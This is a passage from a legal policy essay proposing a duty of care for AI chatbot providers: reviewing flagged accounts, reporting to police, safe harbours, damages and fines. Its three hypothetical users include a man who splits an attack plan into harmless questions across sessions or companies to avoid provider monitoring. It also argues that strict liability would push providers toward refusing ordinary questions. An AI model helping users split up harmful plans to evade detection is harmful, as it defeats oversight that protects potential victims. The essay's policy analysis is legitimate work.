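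| Damages | Injured people can recover for harm that a proper response would probably have prevented. The provider pays its share of the fault, or the whole sum if its staff knew of the danger. | Strict liability with a cap; fines alone |

The trigger is wider than California's current rule for therapists, which would let an AI provider ignore a user who described a massacre without saying where it would happen. A trigger based on dangerous information would be too wide, because it would cover chemistry students.

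Unlike OpenAI's test before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the police clause does not require an attack to be imminent, so a credible plan to attack next winter is still a reason to call the police. This also means providers will report more people who would have changed their minds.

The safe harbour is stricter than the one for Texas bars, because a provider loses its protection if its staff knew of the danger and ignored it. If audits counted only as evidence, as they do under California's SB 813, providers would have more reason to exceed the auditor's standards but less reason to pay for an audit.

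If an AI provider pays only its share of the damages, victims may get very little, since the attacker is often dead or penniless. But a provider that always had to pay in full might owe millions for a small mistake. The model rule makes the provider pay in full only when its staff knew of the danger. That could tempt a company to keep its staff ignorant, which is one reason the duty includes reasonable monitoring. A regulator could also fine a provider that failed to monitor, even if nobody was hurt.

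Fines would also make causation less of an obstacle. A provider could often defeat a claim for damages by showing that the attacker would have got the same help from a competitor, but it could not use that argument against a fine for ignoring its flags.

### Three users

Over a month, a novelist writing about a woman who poisons her neighbour asks a chatbot which poisons are hard to detect, how the police would investigate, and how the character would feel afterwards. The provider's software flags her eleven times. Under the model duty, the chatbot can help with the plot and the character while withholding an exact recipe, which few readers would miss. An employee reviews her account, sees six chapters of a novel and clears her. The provider should record that decision, as a pharmacist records how she resolved a red flag, so that a twelfth flag doesn't restart the review.

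A stranger has still read the writer's unfinished book, and the model duty gives her no remedy for that. Under strict liability, the provider might refuse to discuss poison with her. If the duty covered only what employees had read, nobody would have looked at her account or a real poisoner's.

The second user is the man in the Larkspur example. Nobody read the twenty flags on his account before the shooting at his former workplace. Larkspur has broken the model duty, because reasonable monitoring includes reading an account with that many flags. It has no safe harbour, because it ignored its own rule about reviews.

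The victims' families must still show what a review would have changed. If the shooter had named the office and the day, a reviewer should have called the police, who might have stopped him. If he had only complained bitterly, the reviewer might have only restricted his account. In that case, the families would probably lose if he already owned the rifle, even though Larkspur was plainly careless. They would be much better off under strict liability, but only if they could prove that the chatbot's answers contributed to the shooting.

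Another man divides his plan into harmless questions. On Monday he asks when a library is busiest, on Wednesday how to clean a rifle, and a week later how long an ambulance takes to reach the town centre. The model duty applies to the messages taken together, so the provider may have to notice the pattern if all three questions come from one account. To do that, it must keep his old conversations and use software to search them for connections. It must do the same with the conversations of innocent users who own a rifle and visit a library.

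If he puts each question to a different company, none of them can see the plan. The thirteen pharmacies in *Sanchez* had a similar problem, which states now address with shared prescription databases. A shared database of worrying chatbot conversations would be far more intrusive, because most of the people in it would have done nothing except ask a question. The model duty does not require any company to refuse this man, and he may kill someone as a result. Under strict liability, a company could protect itself only by refusing to answer ordinary questions, such as when the library is busy.
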